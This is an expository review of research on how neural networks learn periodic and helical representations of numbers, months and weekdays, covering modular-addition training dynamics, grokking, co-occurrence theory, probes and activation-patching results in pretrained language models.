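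The relevant statistics are conditional probabilities. Given only the first number, every answer is equally likely, so the first number alone gives the gradient no signal. The first useful signal comes from the joint probabilities of the second number and the answer when the first number is fixed. For a first number x, these form a p × p table with 1/p wherever the answer equals the second number plus x, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by this table shifts its entries by x places and divides them by p.

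Two such shifts have the same effect in either order, so all the tables share a set of eigenvectors, vectors that each table only multiplies by a number. For a shift of one place, an eigenvector must satisfy q(s + 1) = λ · q(s) for some number λ. Going once around all p places returns to the start, so λᵖ = 1. The only solutions are the complex waves exp(2πiks/p) and their multiples. The Fourier basis thus follows because adding x shifts the answer by x, whatever the second number is. Karkada and colleagues make a similar argument about words, using calendar distance instead of modular sums.

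In this basis, the early dynamics again separate by frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* allows the two numbers separate weights and adds weight decay, so a neuron's fastest-growing wave has to start growing rapidly before the decay shrinks it away. If it does, that frequency dominates and the phases approach γ = α + β. The theory requires an activation that is smooth near zero, which excludes ReLU, and the experiments in the main text use GELU, which is smooth.

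The statistical approach also applies to incomplete tables, which the margin proof excludes. When some pairs are missing or have random labels, the gradient contains an error that averages to zero over random choices of the training set. The error's variance grows with the share of missing or mislabelled pairs and falls with the modulus. This makes it less surprising that waves appear in networks trained on part of the table, though the bound applies only while the weights are small. The same method can be used on other operations, and the frequency it predicts for XOR appeared in experiments.

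### Inputs that already contain waves

Everything so far concerns one-hot inputs, where no frequency is special initially. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study a broader set of encodings. They represent the number a by shifting a pattern of p values, called the template, a places around a circle. The network receives the shifted templates for a and b and must output the template shifted by a + b. A one-hot encoding is the special case in which the template is a single 1 followed by zeros.

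Their theory divides the neurons into two groups. Dormant neurons have weights close to zero and barely affect the output, while active neurons have grown large enough to matter. Each dormant neuron changes on its own in the direction that increases its utility, defined as

U = average over all inputs of ⟨output of the neuron, target − output of the network⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so utility measures how well the neuron's output matches the remaining error. When a neuron's weights are near zero, their direction changes much faster than their size. A dormant neuron therefore turns towards a direction of high utility before it grows. When one becomes active, the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and therefore which directions have high utility for the dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats. The loss falls in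 steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

For modular addition with squared activations, Kunin and colleagues prove that the highest utility a neuron of length 1 can reach at frequency k is

√(2/(27p³)) · |x̂(k)|³,

where |x̂(k)| is the strength of frequency k in the template. The cube arises because the template appears three times, in both inputs and in the target. The utility has no local maxima apart from waves at the strongest frequency, so almost every dormant neuron turns towards that one. Six neurons at this frequency are enough to remove it completely from the error, after which the next strongest frequency has the highest utility.

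In their example, p = 20 and the template is the sum of three cosines, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network has 18 neurons, six for each frequency. Learning a frequency lowers the squared-error loss by |x̂(k)|²/p. From an initial value of 6.56, the theory gives these steps:

| Frequency | Strength | Highest utility, relative to frequency 5 | Drop in loss | Loss afterwards |
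|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 5.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The minimum wait for a new frequency is inversely proportional to its highest utility and to the size of the largest dormant neuron. If the dormant neurons stayed the same size, the waits would be in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64. In the experiment, the network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its outputs went from a rough to an accurate version of the template. The neurons ended up in three groups, one for each frequency, with different phases within each group.

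A one-hot template has a strength of 1 at every frequency, so the highest utilities are all equal. The random initial weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron learns, as in the lottery of He and colleagues. The utility at the start of training is also the same quantity as before, the class-weighted margin multiplied by (p − 1)/p, so the accounts agree about one-hot inputs. With a structured template, the encoding determines the order of the frequencies, though chance still affects details such as the phases.

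This is the more relevant case for language models, whose number embeddings have clear peaks at certain periods. An addition circuit that forms on these embeddings might use the strongest waves first. The theorem does not establish this, because the embeddings change during training and are not shifted copies of one template.

Kunin and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that a whole group of neurons at one frequency becomes active at once. They prove that their staircase matches gradient flow in the limit of very small initial weights, but only for a much simpler linear network. For modular addition, the evidence for the match is numerical.

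### Grokking as a sequence of stages

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay. They divide the run into three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorizes. It first learns the training pairs that occur in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on those that occur in only one order drops to zero. It then learns those too. All the waves in a neuron grow during this stage but at different rates, so each neuron already has a leading frequency, with noise at the others. By the end, accuracy on the held-out pairs is around 70%, but only because the network treats both inputs identically, so it gets 5 + 3 right if it has memorized 3 + 5. It still fails on the pairs it has seen in neither order, which average fewer than 40 of the 529 with this split.

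The second stage removes most of the noise. The training loss still pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks the weaker frequencies in each neuron. The loss on held-out pairs falls sharply. The third stage begins at about step 10,000, when the training loss is so low that weight decay is the main remaining force. The weights shrink, and accuracy climbs slowly to 100%.

This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the useful circuit grows while progress appears stalled. It also shows that the frequency that will dominate each neuron is already ahead while the network is memorizing, so weight decay mostly removes the others. He and colleagues see a parallel in Tian's (2025) *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization*, where hidden features at first hardly change, then develop independently, and finally interact.

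Networks generalize only with the right amount of weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* trained networks on 80% of the pairs and gave a tenth of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, the networks memorized all the training examples, including the randomly labelled ones, and got none of the held-out pairs right. With a coefficient of 0.0001, they got close to 100% of the held-out pairs right but still fit the random labels. At 0.0005 they generalized and no longer fit the random labels, and at 0.001 they failed to learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero during training. The few that grew had nearly pure frequencies, and the correctly labelled examples drove almost all of their growth.

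At the very beginning of training, loss fell faster on the mislabelled examples than on the correct ones. Among pairs that share a first number, random labels sometimes repeat, while correct answers never do. A network can use these repeats by looking at one number alone, which is easier than learning how the two combine.

A network can generalize before its training loss approaches zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks of 512 ReLU neurons each on arithmetic modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance. Throughout this window, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss stayed above zero and varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

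The hidden neurons kept changing while the loss was flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured how much of the variation in the neurons' activity depends only on the sum a + b, and this share rose from about 2% to 12%. Even the maximum-margin network reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, so 12% is larger than it sounds. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons, using only the training pairs. These weights reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did, so the output layer lagged behind the hidden layer.

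These networks were trained with an unusual rule that gives every update the same length, however small the gradient is. The weights can therefore keep moving on a plateau where ordinary gradient descent might nearly stop. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that features can improve while the loss stays flat, but their proof assumes specially constructed initial weights and does not show that training from random weights reaches such a state.

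### Why some networks keep only a few frequencies

The ReLU networks of He and colleagues used all 11 available frequencies, in line with the margin theorem, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only 5 of 56.

In wide networks with one-hot inputs, neurons settle on frequencies early in training, when the outputs are near zero and the neurons hardly affect each other. Each neuron's frequency therefore doesn't depend on which frequencies the others already cover. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 46 neurons on average, and the chance of missing one is negligible. This explains why these networks use every frequency without appealing to the maximum margin.

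The same reasoning makes the transformer more puzzling, because its neurons evidently did not settle on frequencies independently. It also had 512 neurons, so if each had settled independently on one of the 56 frequencies with equal probability, the chance of missing even one would have been below 1%. The transformer was wide enough to represent all 56 frequencies, which would take 336 neurons at six per frequency, as in the analysis of Kunin and colleagues.

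A likely reason is that the transformer's neurons share one trained embedding, whereas each neuron in the one-hot networks has its own weights for every number. If a few frequencies become stronger in the embedding by chance, they become stronger for every neuron. The embedding then acts like a template with an uneven spectrum, and in the theory of Kunin and colleagues, a frequency with twice the strength has eight times the utility. Most neurons could therefore settle on the frequencies that became strong early. This is an inference from their result, which concerns fixed encodings, and testing it would require an experiment that varies only the embedding.

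Once a few frequencies work well, there is also little to gain from more. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons for p = 23 with weights of fixed size and varied only the number of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 (all) | 0.000000000000007 |

Using all 11 frequencies is the best choice, as the margin theorem would suggest. But once a network has eight, the loss is so small that adding the last three barely lowers it, and there is hardly any gradient to make them grow. Weight decay shrinks every wave at a rate that does not depend on the loss. This shrinkage disappears in the theorem's limit, where the penalty goes to zero, but in a run with ordinary weight decay and a finite number of steps, a frequency that falls behind early may never recover.

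## Circles and waves derived from the statistics of text

A network can develop circles and waves without learning to add. Karkada and colleagues derive them for word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word purely from how often words occur near each other. Their derivation covers cyclic scales such as the months and open-ended ones such as historical years, and it predicts the frequency and relative strength of every wave. But for ordinary numbers, it predicts a peak at period 10 only if the text contains a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

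### From word counts to embeddings

The co-occurrence probability P(i, j) measures how often words i and j appear close together in a text. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give nearer pairs more weight. Because common words occur near almost everything, the informative quantity is the ratio of P(i, j) to P(i) · P(j), the value it would have if the two words were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

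PMI(i, j) = log(P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))).

It is zero for independent words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance would produce. The derivation uses a close approximation whose values stay between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) · P(j)) / (½ · (P(i, j) + P(i) · P(j))).

For two words that occur together twice as often as chance, the PMI is 0.69 and M is 0.67.

Word2vec, a widely used embedding method, adjusts its vectors so that words that often occur together have large inner products. According to an earlier result that Karkada and colleagues rely on, this training approximately finds the vectors whose inner products are closest to the entries of M in total squared error. If the vectors have d coordinates, the solution uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ gives word i the coordinate √λ · φ(i), where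 φ(i) is the eigenvector's entry for that word.

In practice d is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the embeddings keep only the strongest patterns in the counts. The derivation starts with the simpler case where d is large enough to keep every pattern. The inner products between the twelve month vectors then equal the corresponding entries in M, so it is enough to study this 12 × 12 block.

### Why the months form a circle

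Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry, meaning that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same entry in M as June and August, or December and February. C(s) denotes the entry for two months that are s months apart. The block is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

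Number the months from 0 to 11 and apply the block to a complex wave that completes n turns per year. The result at month j is

Σₛ C(s) · exp(2πi·n(j + s)/12) = [Σₛ C(s) · exp(2πi·ns/12)] · exp(2πi·nj/12).

The bracket does not depend on j, so the wave is an eigenvector, whatever the function C may be. Since C is the same forwards and backwards in time, the eigenvalue is real:

λₙ = Σₛ C(s) · cos(2πns/12).

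The waves for n and −n share this eigenvalue and combine into a cosine and a sine. As long as λₙ is positive, they give month j the coordinates

√(λₙ/6) · (cos(2πnj/12), sin(2πnj/12)).

Both coordinates have the same amplitude, so for n = 1 the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Each n from 2 to 5 gives another pair of coordinates. For n = 6, only the cosine remains, as for period 2 in number embeddings. Subtracting the average of the twelve vectors removes the constant wave, n = 0.

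The function C, called the kernel, determines how strong each wave is. In Wikipedia it falls off roughly exponentially with the time between months. Karkada and colleagues measure this time on a scale where a full year has length 2, with a parameter σ for how slowly the kernel falls. They add up the contributions from every way around the year, since April is three months after one January and nine months before the next. With many equally spaced words, the power of the n-th wave is proportional to

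2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

With only L words, the exact expression is proportional to

(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q · cos(2πn/L) + q²), where q = exp(−2/(σL)).

For twelve months and σ = 1, the wave with two turns per year has 29% of the power of the wave with one turn, and the wave with three turns has 15%. This is why the two strongest directions show a plain circle. The third strongest direction bends the circle up and down twice a year, which gives the saddle shape that researchers had already seen in three-dimensional plots of months.

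### Years and other open-ended scales

Historical years don't wrap around, so their block of M is constant along its diagonals but not circulant, and the previous proof fails at the two ends. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential kernel exp(−|x − y|/σ), with the years spread evenly from −1 to 1. Where x ≠ y, the kernel's second derivative is the kernel divided by σ², so applying 1 − σ² · d²/dx² leaves only a spike at x = y. Up to a constant factor, that operation is therefore the inverse of multiplying by the kernel. The two have the same eigenvectors, and those of the second derivative are sines and cosines.

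The ends of the range restrict which frequencies are possible, and these are no longer whole numbers of waves. The odd-numbered components are sines, sin(kx), with tan k = −σk. The even-numbered components are cosines from which the average has been subtracted, and their condition is tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). The power is again proportional to 2σ / (1 + σ²k²). For σ = 1, solving these equations gives:

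| Component | Waves across the whole range | Power relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.12 |

The first component rises steadily through the middle three quarters of the range and turns back slightly near each end. The second bends the straight timeline into an arch, and the later ones add finer ripples in further directions.

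That first component resembles the linear term in the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. A linear probe may be able to recover the size of a number or the date of an event even if the model has no separate linear term, because enough waves of different frequencies can add up to approximately a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove for closed cycles that the squared error of the best such sum falls at least as fast as one over the number of components. In their experiment with embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years followed this rate.

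### Tests on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most frequent words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The months' block was close to circulant, and the exponential kernel fitted it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. A uniform error on the diagonal shifts all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The years' block also depended mainly on the distance between years, once the fit included a constant offset.

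In the embeddings computed from these counts, months formed a circle and years formed a rippled line, as predicted. The 365 calendar dates, each treated as a single word, also traced the predicted curves when plotted on pairs of components. The main exception was May, whose vector also reflects the verb "may", so the team left it out when choosing the directions for the plot. The years of the two world wars made small kinks in the timeline because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

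The theory was less accurate about the overall size of the waves. Its simplest version requires M to have no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia data are negative. A weaker version allows negative eigenvalues but is harder to fit. The predicted frequencies and relative strengths of the waves still agreed with the data.

The language model experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Each month was inserted into a short sentence, and the residual stream was recorded at the last token. The months again formed a loop, and May moved into its proper place across the layers, since the sentence made clear that it was a month. Historical years formed a rippled curve, and the representations of American states varied gradually across the map. This agreement with the theory is empirical. The theorems concern embeddings built from pairs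 of words, and they do not guarantee that a transformer, which also uses word order and longer context, will keep the same geometry.

### Why the circle survives without the months' shared occurrences

Removing the statistics of how often months occur near each other does not destroy the circle, so those co-occurrences can't be its only source. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edits the counts instead. It sets P(i, j) to P(i) · P(j) for every pair of months, which turns the whole 12 × 12 block of M into zeros. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the deleted entries.

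The explanation involves the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose that each such word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

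P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K measures how far the two seasonal patterns overlap. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption before, now follows from a latent variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once.

In this model, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Setting the months' block to zero changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely change. The other words then determine the positions of the month vectors. For this to work, the embedding must have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, because in the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with enough coordinates to reproduce M exactly would also reproduce the zeros.

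Adding ten strongly seasonal words to a matrix that otherwise contained only the months was enough to restore the months' order. Adding the number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not. With words drawn from the 100 most seasonal ones, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words used. It fell more slowly with random words.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) reports a similar effect of compression in autoencoders, which must reconstruct their input from a smaller number of internal values. An autoencoder trained on data about which words appear together in Wikipedia passages arranged the months in a circle. In a synthetic test with twelve cyclically correlated features, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle with fewer than six internal values and in opposite pairs with six to ten.

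### From months to numbers

The integers from 0 to 999 look like another open-ended scale, and Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of one. But their formula gives the most power to the slowest waves. On a closed cycle of 1,000 numbers, a wave of period 10 makes 100 turns. With σ = 1, its power relative to the wave with one turn is

(1 + π²) / (1 + 100²π²) ≈ 0.00011,

or about one ten-thousandth. The formula for open-ended scales gives about half of that. Their paper contains no such calculation, which simply puts 1,000 numbers into the formula for months.

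The period-10 wave is weak, and it doesn't stand out from its neighbours because power falls smoothly as the number of turns rises. The wave with 99 turns is about 2% stronger than the one with 100, and the wave with 101 turns is about 2% weaker. Changing σ makes the spectrum steeper or flatter but never creates a peak at period 10. An exponential kernel can therefore account for something like the linear term of the helix but not for its short-period circles.

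The text itself must also have a period of ten, but a very weak one is enough. Suppose that numbers whose difference is a multiple of ten occur together slightly more often than other pairs, so that C contains an extra term 0.0001 · cos(2πs/10). This term would be almost invisible in a plot, since the smooth kernel has a height of about 1.3. But because the contributions from all 1,000 numbers add in phase, it would raise the power at period 10 nearly sixfold without changing the power at neighbouring frequencies.

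In real text, round numbers probably occur together more often than other pairs with the same last digit, such as 23 and 53, which would break the full translation symmetry. A weaker symmetry still produces the right periods. If part of M depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, its eigenvectors repeat every ten numbers, and any such pattern contains only a constant and waves of period 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. This would restrict the peaks to those periods, but it does not explain why 2, 5 and 10 should stand out among them, which depends on the actual counts.

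Karkada and colleagues do not derive or measure the counts for ordinary numbers. Digits appear in their results only as a complication, because Gemma 2 2B reads numbers one digit at a time and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, therefore have similar internal states. This similarity comes from how the model splits numbers into tokens, so it can't explain periodic embeddings in models where 417 is a single token.

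Fu and colleagues examined the missing case two months later. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several classical methods, including word2vec and GloVe, which also learns from co-occurrence. These methods are never trained to predict the results of sums, so ordinary text must be able to produce these periods. However, linear probes recovered the last digit only moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe for the remainder modulo 10 scored 29.3 on word2vec embeddings and 27.1 on embeddings based on positive PMI values, compared with 85.4 on a transformer trained on the same text. Co-occurrence counts, at least as these methods use them, therefore account for only part of what the transformer learns about last digits.

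The peaks can also arise in a way that the derivation excludes. Fu and colleagues found them even in transformers trained on text whose numbers had been replaced at random, preserving only how often each number occurs. In such text, numbers are independent of the words around them, so their entries in M are zero and the theory predicts no geometry. These peaks must therefore come from the uneven frequencies of numbers, which M divides out.

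### A symmetry of the task and a symmetry of the text

The derivations for modular addition and for months use the same algebra, since both rely on waves being the eigenvectors of shifts. In modular addition, shifts preserve the relation between inputs and answers, and this symmetry is exact because it belongs to the function that the network has to learn. For months, shifts preserve the pattern of co-occurrence only approximately, and this symmetry could fail in a corpus about farming or football.

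*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) shows that the same theory produces splits between categories instead of waves when the statistics have a different symmetry. It applies the theory to a tree of categories, where words that are closer in the tree tend to occur together more often. The tree looks the same when two matching branches are swapped, and the leading eigenvectors separate its branches from coarse to fine, for example plants from animals before birds from fish.

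The two origins also lead to different spectra. In modular addition with one-hot inputs, each neuron learns a single frequency, which is largely determined by chance. The embeddings in the theory of Karkada and colleagues have no hidden neurons and no competition between frequencies. With enough coordinates, they contain every wave at once, each with a strength fixed by the counts. A regular order of strengths that can be calculated from the corpus would therefore be evidence for an origin in text, while an order that changed with the random seed would be evidence against it.

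A circle alone is not evidence for an origin in either text statistics or modular arithmetic. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove that if the similarity of nearby representations depends only on the distance between the concept values they represent, then lengths along the resulting curve are proportional to distances between those values. They assume this link between similarity and distance rather than deriving it from text, so their theorem applies equally to a circle learned from a calendar and to one learned from sums.

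## Periodic and helical number encodings observed in pretrained models

Researchers have found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of nearly every pretrained language model they have analysed. Simple probes can also recover single digits, and usually the whole number, from a model's internal states. The most detailed description of these encodings is Kantamneni and Tegmark's generalized helix. In one of the models they tested, a state computed from the helix formula had most of the real state's effect on the answer to an addition problem.

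### Spectra of number embeddings

GPT-2-XL has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 520. Zhou and colleagues found that periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the Fourier spectrum of these tokens' embeddings. They used a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned on addition, but the embeddings of other pretrained models showed similar peaks.

All four are among the periods that an encoding of the last digit can have. The spectrum alone is not enough to determine which property of the last digit the embeddings encode. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all others has equal power at all the corresponding frequencies. It would produce a peak at period 2 even though it hardly separates odd numbers from even ones. GPT-2 may have something like this coordinate, since Zhou and colleagues found that its number embeddings cluster by size and by whether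 the number is a multiple of ten.

The result also depends on how many numbers go into the Fourier transform. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a peak at period 2 with 360 numbers but not with 361. Because 361 is odd, the second transform has no component with a period of exactly 2, so the power of a period-2 wave spreads over neighbouring frequencies and the peak amplitude drops by about a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a limitation of their Fourier analysis and base their case for period 2 on later tests.

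### Reading digits and whole numbers

A probe gives more specific evidence than a spectrum, because it has to recover a stated property of numbers outside its training set. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it picked the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong in 6% of cases where the units digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a number line, pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should have been the easiest.

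Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit position. Each probe is a linear map from the model's internal state to a plane, trained to map numbers with digit t in that position close to the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)). The angle of a new number's projection then gives its digit. They used the numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing.

From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every base-10 digit of a test number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Llama has one token for each number up to 999, while Mistral has one token per digit, so the shared result can't come simply from splitting numbers into digits. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. Base 5 did better, presumably because the last digits of a number in base 5 follow from its last digits in base 10. Placing the whole number on one circle of 2,000 positions,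 0.18° apart, worked in fewer than 1% of cases.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the number's state in layer 3 to the opposite side of one circle. This should change the corresponding digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325 when applied to the tens digit. The model gave the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for each of the other two, compared with 0.1% when a random number was swapped in. About half of the answers were at least close, such as having the digit off by one. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also represent the digits in other ways or pass some of the information on before layer 3.

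The spectra suggest another reason for the near misses with the units digit. Adding 5 changes a number's parity, so the period-2 wave would also have to flip. The intervention moves the state only within the probe's plane, which may leave the old parity in place. Levy and Geva did not test this explanation.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, decoded whole numbers from the embeddings alone. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier could never learn to recognize a number missing from its training set. Their sinusoidal probe avoids this problem with a fixed table S that lists the values of many sines and cosines for every number from 0 to 999. For an embedding x, the scores of all the numbers are

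f(x) = (W_out · S)ᵀ · (W_in · x),

and training adjusts only the two matrices W. A number that is missing from the training set still has its own entry in the table, so the probe can select it.

The team applied this probe to models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, it identified unseen numbers with very high accuracy and outperformed linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. The frequencies in the table do not follow the decimal system, so this result supports sinusoidal encodings in general more than periods 2, 5 and 10 in particular. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the test to numbers in natural sentences. In six models from three families, sinusoidal probes were slightly less accurate than other probes on a few layers,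 but not consistently so in any model.

Kadlčík and colleagues found that the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999 in the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers until the probe could read them, without training the model on arithmetic. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### Models with and without the peaks

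The broadest published comparison of spectra is by Fu and colleagues, from April 2026. It shows peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in these systems:

| Type | Systems |
|---|---|
| Transformers | GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS |
| Language models that replace some or all of the attention with other mechanisms | Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear |
| Classical word embeddings | GloVe, FastText |

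The peaks therefore do not depend on the transformer architecture. Fu and colleagues prove that the peaks also do not guarantee that a linear probe can read the last digit.

Kadlčík and colleagues found only a faint wave pattern in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, unlike those of the other models, and their sinusoidal probe performed poorly on it. The model still got 99.95% of additions of numbers below 500 right, so accurate addition does not require a clear wave pattern in the embeddings. Either the model adds without clear waves, or it builds them in later layers, which this test did not examine.

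These results all come from models with public weights. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues could study only the answers. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's addition errors were multiples of ten, as were 87% of those made by Google's PaLM-2. This is consistent with a separate encoding of the last digit, but a model could make the same errors by adding digit by digit, without using waves.

### Circles for weekdays and months

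In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles without looking for a particular concept. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped entries that point in similar directions and examined the states that each group could reconstruct. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles, each in a separate group. Mistral 7B had similar circles for days of the week and months.

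Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, so it cannot do this arithmetic despite having the circular representations. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. Their success on the calendar questions evidently does not come from a general method for modular addition.

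Engels and colleagues showed by intervention that the larger models use the circles to answer the calendar questions. They moved the point for one day to the position of another and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the complete state for the other day.

They also reported that "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday's state towards the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states instead. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average states for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved a state around it in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Clock times shifted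 a day's position by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler design. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the residual stream after the first layer rather than the embeddings because earlier work had shown that this layer matters for numerical tasks.

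The spectrum over 360 numbers had its high-frequency peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The states also followed a non-repeating trend: for the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component (the direction in which the states vary most) rose almost in a straight line. Over the full range, this component jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. A co-occurrence kernel that depends only on the distance between numbers, like the one Karkada and colleagues use for calendar years, would not produce this jump.

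In the helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the periodic coordinates of 37 are the cosine and sine of 360° · 37/T for each period T. For T = 10, the angle is 1,332°, or 252° after removing three full turns, so its cosine is −0.31 and its sine is −0.95. The table shows all nine coordinates for 37 and two other numbers, with each cosine before its sine.

| Term | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 38 | 47 |
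| Period 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Period 5 | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10 | −0.31, −0.95 | 0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100 | −0.68, 0.73 | −0.73, 0.68 | −0.98, 0.19 |

The short periods separate 37 from 38 clearly but give 37 and 47 identical coordinates. Only the linear term and the wave of period 100 encode the tens digit. That wave alone would not be enough, because it puts 37 and 38 only 3.6° apart. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *FoNE* about their hand-designed number encoding, which needs several periods because neighbouring numbers become harder to tell apart as the period grows.

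The matrix C maps the nine coordinates to a state of the model. To estimate C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the model's actual states to their first 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict these from the nine coordinates, and converted the result back to the full residual stream. In GPT-J, the waves with longer periods generally had larger amplitudes. Most of the nine directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the direction for the sine of period 100 overlapped with that of the linear term.

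### Patching the helix into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix when it adds. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, such as 52 + 20 instead of 37 + 20. At the position of the 52, they replaced the model's state with the one the helix predicts for 37. They measured how much this raised the logit of 57, the answer to the original sum, and averaged the increase over 100 pairs of sums.

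For comparison, they patched in the complete real state and three simpler approximations: the circle, which is the helix without its linear term; the first nine principal components of the real state; and a polynomial with the powers of a from a to a⁹. The table gives the largest average increase at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Full state | Helix | Circle | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
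| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
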